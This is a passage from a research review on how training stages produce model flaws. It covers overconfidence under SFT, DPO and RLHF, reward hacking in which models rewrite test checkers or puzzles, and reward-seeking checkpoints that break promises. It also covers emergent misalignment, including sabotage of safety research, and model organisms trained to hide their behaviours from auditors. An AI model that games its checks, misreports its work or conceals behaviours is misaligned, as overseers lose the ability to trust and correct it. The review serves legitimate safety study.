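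This result suggests that deference and overconfidence are separate flaws, since a sycophantic model might be expected to trust the user's answer more. However, the researchers wrote all four options into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the test shows only the effect of labeling an answer as the assistant's, not the effect of the model having worked it out.

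The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but the total was between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers and between 198% and 315% when the assistant did. Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore reduces measured overconfidence without any training. Anyone comparing two studies that place the answer in different turns could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the models.

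### Why training might raise confidence

Huang and colleagues found that Tülu 3's base model, Llama 3.1 8B, made near-certain errors on 0.2% of questions. The rate rose to 1.2% after SFT, 2.8% after DPO and 3.8% after RLVR. The largest relative increase came after SFT, and the largest absolute increase came after DPO. Like other checkpoint comparisons, this one shows when the errors increased, but not how much each stage contributed to the final model's errors.

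Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that the training objective is responsible. Pretraining and SFT reward a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right in a share q of cases and answer B in the rest, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If it gives A a probability of p, its average loss is:

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

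This is smallest at p = q, so a model that learns well from representative data is 70% confident when it will be right 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives an average reward of:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

When q is above one half, this keeps rising until p reaches 1. The best policy is therefore to always answer A, and its probabilities no longer carry information about the 30% of cases in which A is wrong. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this change but doesn't alter its direction. In the idealized form of RLHF described earlier, with β = 5, a well-calibrated 70% would become about 94%.

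Their experiment supports only part of this argument. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further on the same data in three ways and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
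| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

SFT greatly improved calibration. GRPO and DPO also lowered the ECE slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute mainly to higher accuracy. Because the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, the experiment is stronger evidence that SFT can repair overconfidence than that rewards created it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. When both methods started from the same models, GRPO raised accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while SFT left them much better calibrated.

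Differences in training data probably explain why near-certain errors became several times as common during Tülu 3's SFT, even if SFT can promote calibration. Xie and colleagues trained on the benchmark tasks themselves, and on questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. A typical SFT dataset contains fluent, assured answers, many of them to questions that the model being trained could not have answered. A model trained to match these answers learns to sound sure whether or not it can answer correctly. This explanation fits a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, which named instruction tuning and synthetic data as main drivers of miscalibration.

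Preference training can also reward confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical responses and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the version with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected the response. In two model families, RLHF with an ordinary reward model generally raised accuracy but made stated confidence less well calibrated.

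Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence scores only on good responses. With this reward model, RLHF on Llama 3 8B produced an ECE 6.4 points lower on grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy was also 2.7 points higher, which could account for some of the improvement. Calibration was still better than that of a model trained with the original reward model on the same prompts, including requests for a confidence score. This is good evidence that the reward model contributes to stated overconfidence, but it is less clear how much it contributes in ordinary training, where responses seldom include a numerical score.

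Huang and colleagues provide comparable evidence for DPO. They changed its objective to limit how much training could widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses when the model was uncertain. In Mistral 7B, this produced up to 35% fewer near-certain errors than standard DPO.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers score answers. Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. The usual scoring explains why models guess when they could abstain, but it does not by itself explain why they attach high confidence to the guess, since confidence does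 not affect the score.

### Changing only the reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested what happens when the reward does take confidence into account. Their models gave an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The researchers kept the questions and the training algorithm the same for each model and changed only the reward. One version paid 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. Another paid 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, the second version pays on average:

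p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

The reward is largest when c = p, so a model gets the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. That maximum is p², which increases with p, so the model also gets more reward by answering as well as possible.

The researchers arranged eight rewards in order, from the one that should leave the most overconfidence to the one that should leave the least. The results largely followed this order across three small models and four datasets, and the reward for correctness alone left the most overconfidence. One model departed from the pattern on one mathematics dataset, which the researchers attribute to badly formatted answers. Accuracy was usually similar across the rewards, staying between 31% and 33% on the hardest questions in one dataset, for example. The differences in overconfidence therefore came from the rewards and not from some models becoming better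 at the task.

Doubling the penalties for miscalibration is enough to upset the balance. Honest confidence then earns p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. With the doubled penalties, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hard questions in one dataset and almost to zero on another dataset. Experiments that use a reward to create or remove overconfidence therefore need to check accuracy too.

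All three models had already been post-trained, so the experiment cannot show where their overconfidence began. A reward for correctness alone may leave it in place, because stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Results from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) are consistent with this. Training OLMo 2's instruction-tuned model to answer questions correctly raised its accuracy from 16% to 62% and cut its ECE from 79 points to 38. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 95% to nearly 100%, so the ECE fell only because accuracy improved. When training also rewarded calibration, accuracy was almost the same and the ECE was 9 points.

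### When difficulty looks like a difference in source

Anything that changes a model's accuracy can also change its overconfidence. Michael and colleagues asked eleven assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence. On average, the assistants were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and, with one exception, underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

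These tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed one in which only difficulty varies. The model is told a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables provide the true probability.

| Margin allowed | Stated confidence | True probability | Gap |
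|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

The same models were badly overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s. It arises because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A straight line through the two rows rises by only 0.56 points of confidence for each point of accuracy.

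Suppose two models follow this line. The one with 80% accuracy on a test would be about 6 points underconfident, and the one with 60% would be about 3 points overconfident. If the first came from SFT and the second from preference training, a researcher could easily conclude that preference training causes overconfidence, although both models translate difficulty into confidence in the same way.

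Training for calibration does not necessarily remove the effect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model trained with a calibration reward was still underconfident on an easier mathematics test and overconfident on two harder ones.

Difficulty cannot explain the main difference between base and post-trained models. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, post-training lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. If confidence had stayed the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have grown by at most 11 points, but the ECE rose by 24 to 36. In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, calibration got worse even though accuracy rose. Difficulty could more easily explain smaller differences, such as those between SFT and DPO checkpoints. To account for it, researchers can compare models on questions that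 both answer with similar accuracy, or report how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. On the life-expectancy test, this slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models, but the two groups differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to any one kind of training.

### Merging a base model with its descendant

To test how an intervention depends on the severity of overconfidence, researchers need versions of a model that are overconfident to different degrees. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, produced such versions by averaging the weights of a base model and its post-trained descendant. In the simplest form:

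merged weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × post-trained weights

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the post-trained one. The procedure requires no training. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, using a variant that interpolates along an arc. Accuracy and ECE are measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last column is a safety score based on toxic language, where higher is better.

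| λ | Accuracy | ECE | Follows instructions | Hard mathematics | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 2.4 points | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 17.3 points | 35.5% | 32.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 26.5 points | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 35.2 points | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 43.0 points | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 53.3 points | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

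The ECE rises steadily while accuracy on the same questions stays within about four points, so question difficulty explains little of the increase. Every version also gets its overconfidence from the same post-training. These versions are therefore close to ideal for an experiment that varies severity and holds the source fixed.

The other columns show the drawback of merging. Halfway between the two models, overconfidence has halved, but the merged model follows instructions much less often than the post-trained one and has lost almost all of the gain in safety. An intervention that asks the model to reconsider its answer before stating its confidence might therefore fail at λ = 0.3 because the model ignores the request. Researchers would have to measure instruction following at each value of λ or choose an intervention that does not rely on it. Dividing all the model's log-odds by a constant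 would lower its confidence without changing its most probable answer, but would not change what training had taught the model.

The steps are also sometimes uneven. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE on the same test stayed between about 5 and 6 points from λ = 0 to λ = 0.9, then jumped to 19 at λ = 1, so nearly all the useful range lies between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

Extrapolating beyond λ = 1 does not produce a more severe flaw. In Gemma 3 12B, raising λ from 1 to 1.2 increased the ECE by 3.2 points, but mainly because accuracy fell by 3.1 points while the model's confidence hardly changed.

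## How demonstrations and reinforcement learning produce reward hacking

Reward hacking can come from imitating examples of cheating as well as from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may leave a tendency to cheat that is too weak to measure, which reinforcement learning then amplifies until the model cheats on almost every task. Training on texts about cheating can also make a model more likely to learn to cheat later.

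### A task with a true reward and a proxy reward

Reward hacking is hard to measure in realistic programming tasks because it takes a lot of work to tell a correct solution from one that merely passes the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a task that avoids this problem. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It also receives the program that checks the answer and can edit both the puzzle and the program before returning them.

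The proxy reward is 1 if the returned program accepts the returned answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Training used only the proxy reward and a reward for correct formatting. The researchers calculated the true reward separately to see when it diverged from the proxy reward.

Eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were first trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the same loophole was open to them throughout.

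### SFT data with 1.2% hacking examples

The researchers then added an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward, a common way to filter training data. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it sometimes cheated, and successful cheats passed the filter. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept, roughly 190, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, so developers who train on another model's filtered output could contaminate their data in the same way.

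After SFT, the models almost never hacked. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the three larger models that had resisted the loophole under reinforcement learning alone began to hack frequently. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80% and 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

SFT also trained the models on more than 15,000 honest solutions, so this comparison does not show that the hacking examples were responsible. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers tested this by removing the hacks from the SFT data and repeating the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model came to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

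This model's flaw therefore comes from both the hacking examples and the faulty reward. Either one alone produced little hacking, but together they led to a hacking rate of 96% in the final test, so we can't assign a fixed share of the flaw to each.

### Why a rate near zero can hide what SFT contributed

Suppose one model hacks once in a thousand attempts and another once in a million. A test on 1,000 puzzles would probably report about 0% for both. Khalifa and colleagues used 32 puzzles in each step of reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each puzzle, which makes 25,600 attempts in 100 steps. The table shows how many hacks to expect from each model if the rates did not change.

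| Chance of a hack per attempt | Log-odds | Expected hacks in 1,000 test attempts | Expected hacks in 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 1 | 26 |
| 0.0001% | −13.8 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that the model produces. The first model will soon hack, earn the reward and become more likely to hack again. The second will probably never try it in these 100 steps. An SFT stage that turned the second model into the first would raise the log-odds of hacking by seven, but the measured hacking rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers could detect the difference before reinforcement learning by writing out a hack and calculating the probability that each model assigns to it.

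*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives some evidence that such early measurement works. It probes checkpoints with a fixed set of responses that earn the proxy reward but fail the true one. The resulting score rises about 40 training steps before the hacking rate does, and it predicts later hacking even among checkpoints that rarely hack.

The starting rate is still not enough to predict when hacking will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes, and noted the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Models with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to reach that point. For the same starting model, the timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem. With more attempts,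 the model reached that point sooner, as the table would suggest, because a rare hack had more chances to appear.

Chance matters too, as it does for other flaws. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training recipe to estimate the typical takeover point in five other runs of the same recipe, the estimate was off by 24% on average.

### Whether the share or the number of hacks matters

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the amount of contamination. They kept the SFT dataset at 2,000 examples and replaced honest solutions with hacks until the hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. They then fine-tuned three models, each with 3 billion parameters, on each version and trained them further with reinforcement learning.

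In all three models, the hacking rate started climbing latest with 5% contamination. Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every contamination level, so the level affected only how quickly it reached that rate. In the other two models, the level also affected the final rate. With 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached 45% to 52% at the higher levels.

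The researchers conclude that the share of hacks in the dataset matters, rather than the number. This test cannot separate the two, because the dataset's size was fixed and the share rose as the number rose from 100 to 400. A comparison with the first experiment better supports their conclusion. Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but about 80% of the time after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000. The share may matter because the larger dataset also gave the model many more honest solutions to learn from. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with work by Souly and colleagues (2025) on data poisoning, in which a fixed number of bad examples was enough to poison a model regardless of the dataset's size.

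A model trained on contaminated SFT data can hack less than one given no SFT. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate reached about 60% under reinforcement learning alone, but only 19% when SFT with 5% contamination came first. The 1,900 honest examples in the SFT data may have taught it to solve puzzles it would otherwise have cheated on. The effect of contaminated data therefore depends on what the model would have done without SFT.

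### Two models that hack in different ways

Khalifa and colleagues examined the hacks of two models in detail. The two differ in how they learned to hack, but also in several other respects:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | SFT with 1.2% hacks, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone |
| Parameters trained | A small added set (LoRA) | All |
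| Hacking rate, most probable output | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Hacking rate, sampled output | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Usual form of hacking | Changes the checking program | Changes the puzzle |

Each model almost always hacks in the same way. The researchers infer that the SFT examples taught the larger model a particular way to cheat as well as a willingness to do so. This is plausible because o4-mini's hacks included changes to the checking program.

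However, the comparison shows only that these two models differ in how they hack as well as how often. A model with 7 billion parameters might tend to use a different exploit from one with 3 billion, regardless of how it learned to hack. The form of hacking might also change as hacking becomes more frequent, in which case the smaller model would have switched after more training. Even the difference in severity depends on the measure, and is 36 percentage points for the most probable output but 25 for sampled output.

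The most direct test would be to give Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the same contaminated SFT before reinforcement learning. If it then changed the checking program, the examples would explain the form of the hack. If it still changed the puzzle, the explanation would be something about the model. The dose experiment already includes a Qwen2.5-3B model with this kind of training, but Khalifa and colleagues report only how often it hacked. A second test could use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone, because the researchers also trained a version with SFT first. Comparing the two versions at checkpoints with equal hacking rates would hold size and severity constant.

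After training on the examples, the models used more than one exploit. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, models trained on the puzzles tended to write code that only produced the expected answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share of hacks rose over the full course of training from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after SFT and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. A judge model identified these hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

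### How the mitigations fared

All four methods tested for preventing hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept the hacking rate below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed widely.

| Mitigation | Effect on honest solutions |
|---|---|
| Removing hacks from the SFT data | About 78% of puzzles solved, the best result |
| Reducing the reward for detected hacks | Recovered and kept improving during training |
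| Instructing the model not to tamper | Settled near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one |
| Telling the model during training that it may hack, then dropping this instruction | Fell early in training, then partly recovered |

The last method, inoculation prompting, had a low hacking rate only in tests without the instruction that allowed hacking. The model hacked almost every time while the instruction was present. The idea is that the model learns to hack when told it may, rather than as a general habit.

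Filtering the SFT data worked best and addresses the source directly, but it requires someone to check every example against the true reward. The penalty requires only a program that detects tampering, and it also reduced hacking on other tasks. On HumanEval, the largest penalty lowered the share of hacks from 38% to 15%. The tests of all four methods used a model whose hacking depended on contaminated SFT data. Filtering could not help Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without that data, and the other three methods might also work differently on that model.

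### Scarce honest rewards and the choice of host model

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wanted to study reward hacking that came from their own training, so they chose Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B as host models. Both date from late 2024, before developers routinely included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A newer model might already have learned to exploit tests or to avoid doing so, and either habit could be mistaken for an effect of the experiment.

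When these models could rewrite the tests for difficult coding problems, Phi-4-mini ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. Many of their attempts rewrote the tests from the first training step, but their solutions failed the rewritten tests. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success, and finally returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that their solutions always passed. So although the models had none of the earlier training that Wu and Tang wanted to exclude, they already tended to rewrite tests, and reinforcement learning turned that tendency into an exploit. The tendency may have come from the ordinary practice of writing tests along with code.

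The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain why failure at the honest task matters. It compares the reward r of each attempt with other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose one of eight attempts is a successful hack. If the other seven fail, the hack's advantage is about 2.6. If four of the others succeed honestly, the hack's advantage is about 0.8, and the honest solutions get the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces hacks most on problems that the model can't solve.

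Wu and Tang tested this by limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower they set the limit, the sooner hacking took over. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, though Llama did. Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over earlier when training began with easy problems. They suggest a similar reason, since this order left the hard problems concentrated near the end.

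The same models may also behave differently across studies because honest solutions earn rewards less often in some tasks than in others. Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack under reinforcement learning alone in the arithmetic task, but all three hacked at least 75% of the time in Wu and Tang's coding task. The coding problems were much harder for these models. Even after training without access to the tests, Llama solved only 6.8% of them. Earlier reinforcement learning does not explain the difference between the studies or reliably prevent hacking, because the Qwen3 models had already gone through it and Llama had not.

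### Learning from examples and from documents

Other studies use a much larger share of hacking examples than the 1.2% in the arithmetic task. Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on a dataset made up mostly of deliberate hacks and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) covers both demonstrations and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o imitated 6,000 examples of hacking, while a version of o3-mini learned to cheat because a weak grader rewarded it. Both scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment, although hacking was linked to some misaligned behavior on narrower tests. The similarity is hard to interpret because the two models differ and nobody matched how often they hacked.

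Training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can change how often a model hacks. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of invented texts, one about a Claude model that always hacks and one about a Claude model that never does. They trained copies of a Claude Haiku base model on each set. The hacking rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Realistic further training left only small differences and largely removed the most serious behaviors.

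But the documents could still affect later learning. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues applied SFT after training on the documents, and all the models then reasoned little about how to maximize reward. After reinforcement learning that accepted hacks, every model hacked more, and those trained on documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. A check before the reinforcement learning would not have revealed this difference, and the same is true of the contaminated SFT data.

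In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), models learned about possible hacks from a prompt or from documents before training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. They learned to exploit the loopholes and then showed broader misalignment, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated this with open models. Training on 70,000 documents taught the models about the hacks but barely increased hacking before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models hacked reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did. All four could learn to hack when a prompt described the exploits. The Olmo models were trained on the documents before any post-training and the GPT-OSS models after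 theirs, so either the model family or its training history could explain the difference. The comparison runs closed the loopholes but kept the documents, so they cannot show how much the Olmo models' hacking depended on the documents.

### The same framing in a prompt and in documents

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether it matters how a model receives the idea that hacking is acceptable. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the idea either in a prompt during reinforcement learning or through 56,000 documents beforehand. The documents presented hacking as useful because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The reinforcement learning used coding problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating.

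Models that learned to hack without the framing became more misaligned on unrelated tests, such as one that gives them a chance to falsely incriminate a colleague. Models with the framing in their prompt also hacked, but scored about the same as models that had never hacked. The document-trained models described hacking favorably and defended this view when challenged, yet they became the most misaligned. Their average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for models that hacked without the framing.

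By the end of training, both groups hacked almost every time, so their hacking was equally severe on the usual measure. However, their different training histories led to different behavior elsewhere. The documents had already raised misalignment on one test before reinforcement learning, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers excluded that test.

Jose and Stastny suggest that training a model on documents can create a new association but does not easily break an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad character. To test whether documents can create an association, they trained a model on documents that linked hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it appealed to consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Learning to hack without these documents had little effect on such answers.

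Another difference is that the prompt was present whenever the model hacked, while the documents came earlier and the model may not have recalled them. The result comes from one model and one set of coding problems. A larger or more specific collection of documents might have worked better.

### Reward-seeking during one training run

A model may repeat an exploit that worked before, or it may work out what the grader will reward and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for the second tendency, which they call reward-seeking. They fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one behavior and the developer prefers the alternative, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model chooses a behavior more often when the documents describe it as the grader's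 preference, it is giving the grader more weight than the developer.

The researchers applied this test to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run did not include safety training. In one task, the model must promise not to use a certain tool but needs that tool to finish. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
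|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when honesty seemed advantageous.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend across four checkpoints when the supposed preferences concerned harmless coding style, such as the choice of quotation marks. On average, the grader's influence grew during training. The differences changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the developer, so the trend is unlikely to arise only because later checkpoints absorb documents better. But the trend comes from a single run, with no comparison run under a different reward, so we can't tell which feature of the training caused it.

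The test also distinguishes between models that already hack. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to produce versions of two open models that tamper with tests. The average influence of the grader's supposed preference on one choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Demonstrations can produce a similar sensitivity to the grader. To validate their test, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of gpt-oss-120b on examples of an assistant that tries to please the grader. When the grader's supposed preference conflicted with that of users, this model's behavior shifted by 81 percentage points, compared with 83 for the version that learned to hack through reinforcement learning. The two models have the same base model and nearly the same severity on this measure, but their reward-seeking comes from different training.

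## Building the same flaw from different sources at equal severity

To separate the effect of a flaw's source from the effect of its severity, researchers need models that acquired the same flaw through different kinds of training and have it to the same degree. Released models rarely meet these conditions, so researchers have to train their own. They choose a host model, define the flaw precisely, install it through several kinds of training, adjust each kind until the flaw is equally severe, and check on new prompts that the severity still matches. Skipping the adjustment saves a lot of work but leaves the results open to more than one explanation, as happened in AuditBench.

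### AuditBench: 56 models with unequal severity

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) installed 14 hidden behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and writing code that merely returns the expected test answers. They installed each behavior either by SFT on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or by training on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that has it. They then trained every model not to disclose its behavior when questioned, using either SFT or the preference method KTO. This gives four models for each behavior, or 56 in total.

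A language model acting as an investigator questioned each model and tried to identify the behavior. Models trained on documents were easier to audit. Averaged over sets of tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models further trained with SFT, but in only 22.2% on demonstration-trained models further trained with KTO. Much of this advantage depended on the tools. Using only chat, the investigator succeeded about 40% of the time on document-trained models and 34% on demonstration-trained ones, both further trained with SFT. A tool that had the model continue plain text raised the success rate on document-trained models to 86.6%, perhaps because they had learned from plain text.

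The researchers measured how strong each behavior was but did not equalize these strengths or adjust for them. They put each model through 50 scenarios designed to draw out its behavior and counted the responses that a judge model scored at 5 or more out of 10. Every model had more of these responses than the original Llama. But if the document-trained models showed their behaviors more often, the investigator would have found them more easily whatever the training method. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference in auditing results comes from the documents.

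Adjusting for the published strength scores would help only a little. With 50 scenarios, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The same process also generated the scenarios and the demonstrations, which might inflate the scores of models that learned the behavior from demonstrations. And the sources overlap, because every model's further training included 1,000 demonstrations of the behavior, even if the model had learned it from documents.

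Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before the training against disclosure, models trained on demonstrations admitted their behavior on about 9% of test prompts, while models trained on documents did so on about 51%. This difference is hard to explain by strength alone. The documents describe the behavior in words, which a model can repeat when someone asks about it.

### Matching a behavior across seven training methods

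In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues equalized severity before comparing training methods. They used two host models of about 1 billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and three harmless behaviors: stating false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. The collection has 61 models (54 in an earlier version).

The most realistic of their seven methods repeats OLMo 2's own DPO stage with less than 2.5% of the preference pairs altered or added. The other six train a finished model further on preference pairs, demonstrations or documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The researchers adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the amount of data until the methods produced the flaw at similar rates on one set of prompts, then measured those rates again on 435 other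 prompts. The table shows the result for the cake facts in OLMo 2.

| Training method | Examples seen | Examples about cake | Responses with a false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Original DPO stage with added pairs | 378,301 | about 9,100 | 30.6% |
| Later DPO | 2,688 | 2,688 | 28.5% |
| Later DPO, half unrelated data | 13,504 | 6,752 | 29.7% |
| Demonstrations | 3,584 | 3,584 | 30.6% |
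| Demonstrations, half unrelated data | 6,720 | 3,360 | 29.0% |
| Documents | 960 | 960 | 23.4% |
| Documents, half unrelated data | 1,440 | 720 | 24.4% |

The methods needed between about 700 and 9,100 examples about cake to reach roughly the same rate, so equal amounts of training would have produced flaws of very unequal severity. The document-trained models fell short of that rate, but every other rate is within six percentage points of the first method's. The test can't confirm a much closer match, because with 435 prompts, chance alone can produce a six-point gap between two equally severe models.

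The researchers also kept the content of the training data similar. They used the preferred responses from the DPO pairs as demonstrations, so those two methods trained the model on the same answers. They could not start every method from the same point, because the altered DPO stage has to begin before DPO and the other methods begin after it. For Gemma, they first ran an ordinary DPO stage, which gave the models they trained later a comparable history.

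A match in severity holds for particular models, and training again with the same recipe can produce a model that doesn't match. A laboratory therefore has to measure every model it builds. When the researchers repeated one of the DPO recipes with the data in a different order, the rate fell from 29.7% to 24.1% in one run and 23.0% in another.

Finding the right amount of training is mostly trial and error, but interpolating between trial runs can narrow the search. Suppose a laboratory wants a sycophancy rate of 40%, and that training on 1,000 examples gives 22% while 4,000 examples give 58%. In log-odds, these rates are −1.27 and 0.32, and the target is −0.41, which is 54% of the way from the first to the second. If each doubling of the data raises the log-odds by the same amount, the laboratory needs about 1,000 × 4^0.54 ≈ 2,100 examples.

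Researchers then have to test the resulting model on fresh prompts. If they train ten versions and keep the one that scores closest to a 40% target on 100 prompts, that score is partly luck. A target in the middle of the scale works best because it avoids the ceiling and floor effects described earlier.

### What still differed at equal severity

Szablewski and colleagues then used four tools to try to discover each behavior from the model's internal activity. The first is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The second amplifies the difference in activity between the organism and the model it came from, to exaggerate whatever the training changed. The other two translate that difference into words.

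The tools' success varied widely with the training method. The oracle's accuracy averaged 41% over the trained models but only 11% for those with an altered DPO stage. The ranking of the other methods changed from one behavior to the next, so documents were not generally worse at hiding a behavior, contrary to what AuditBench suggested, at least in these much smaller models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference to the tools' success, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the variation. However, the researchers tested this only for the cake facts, which the tools seldom detected.

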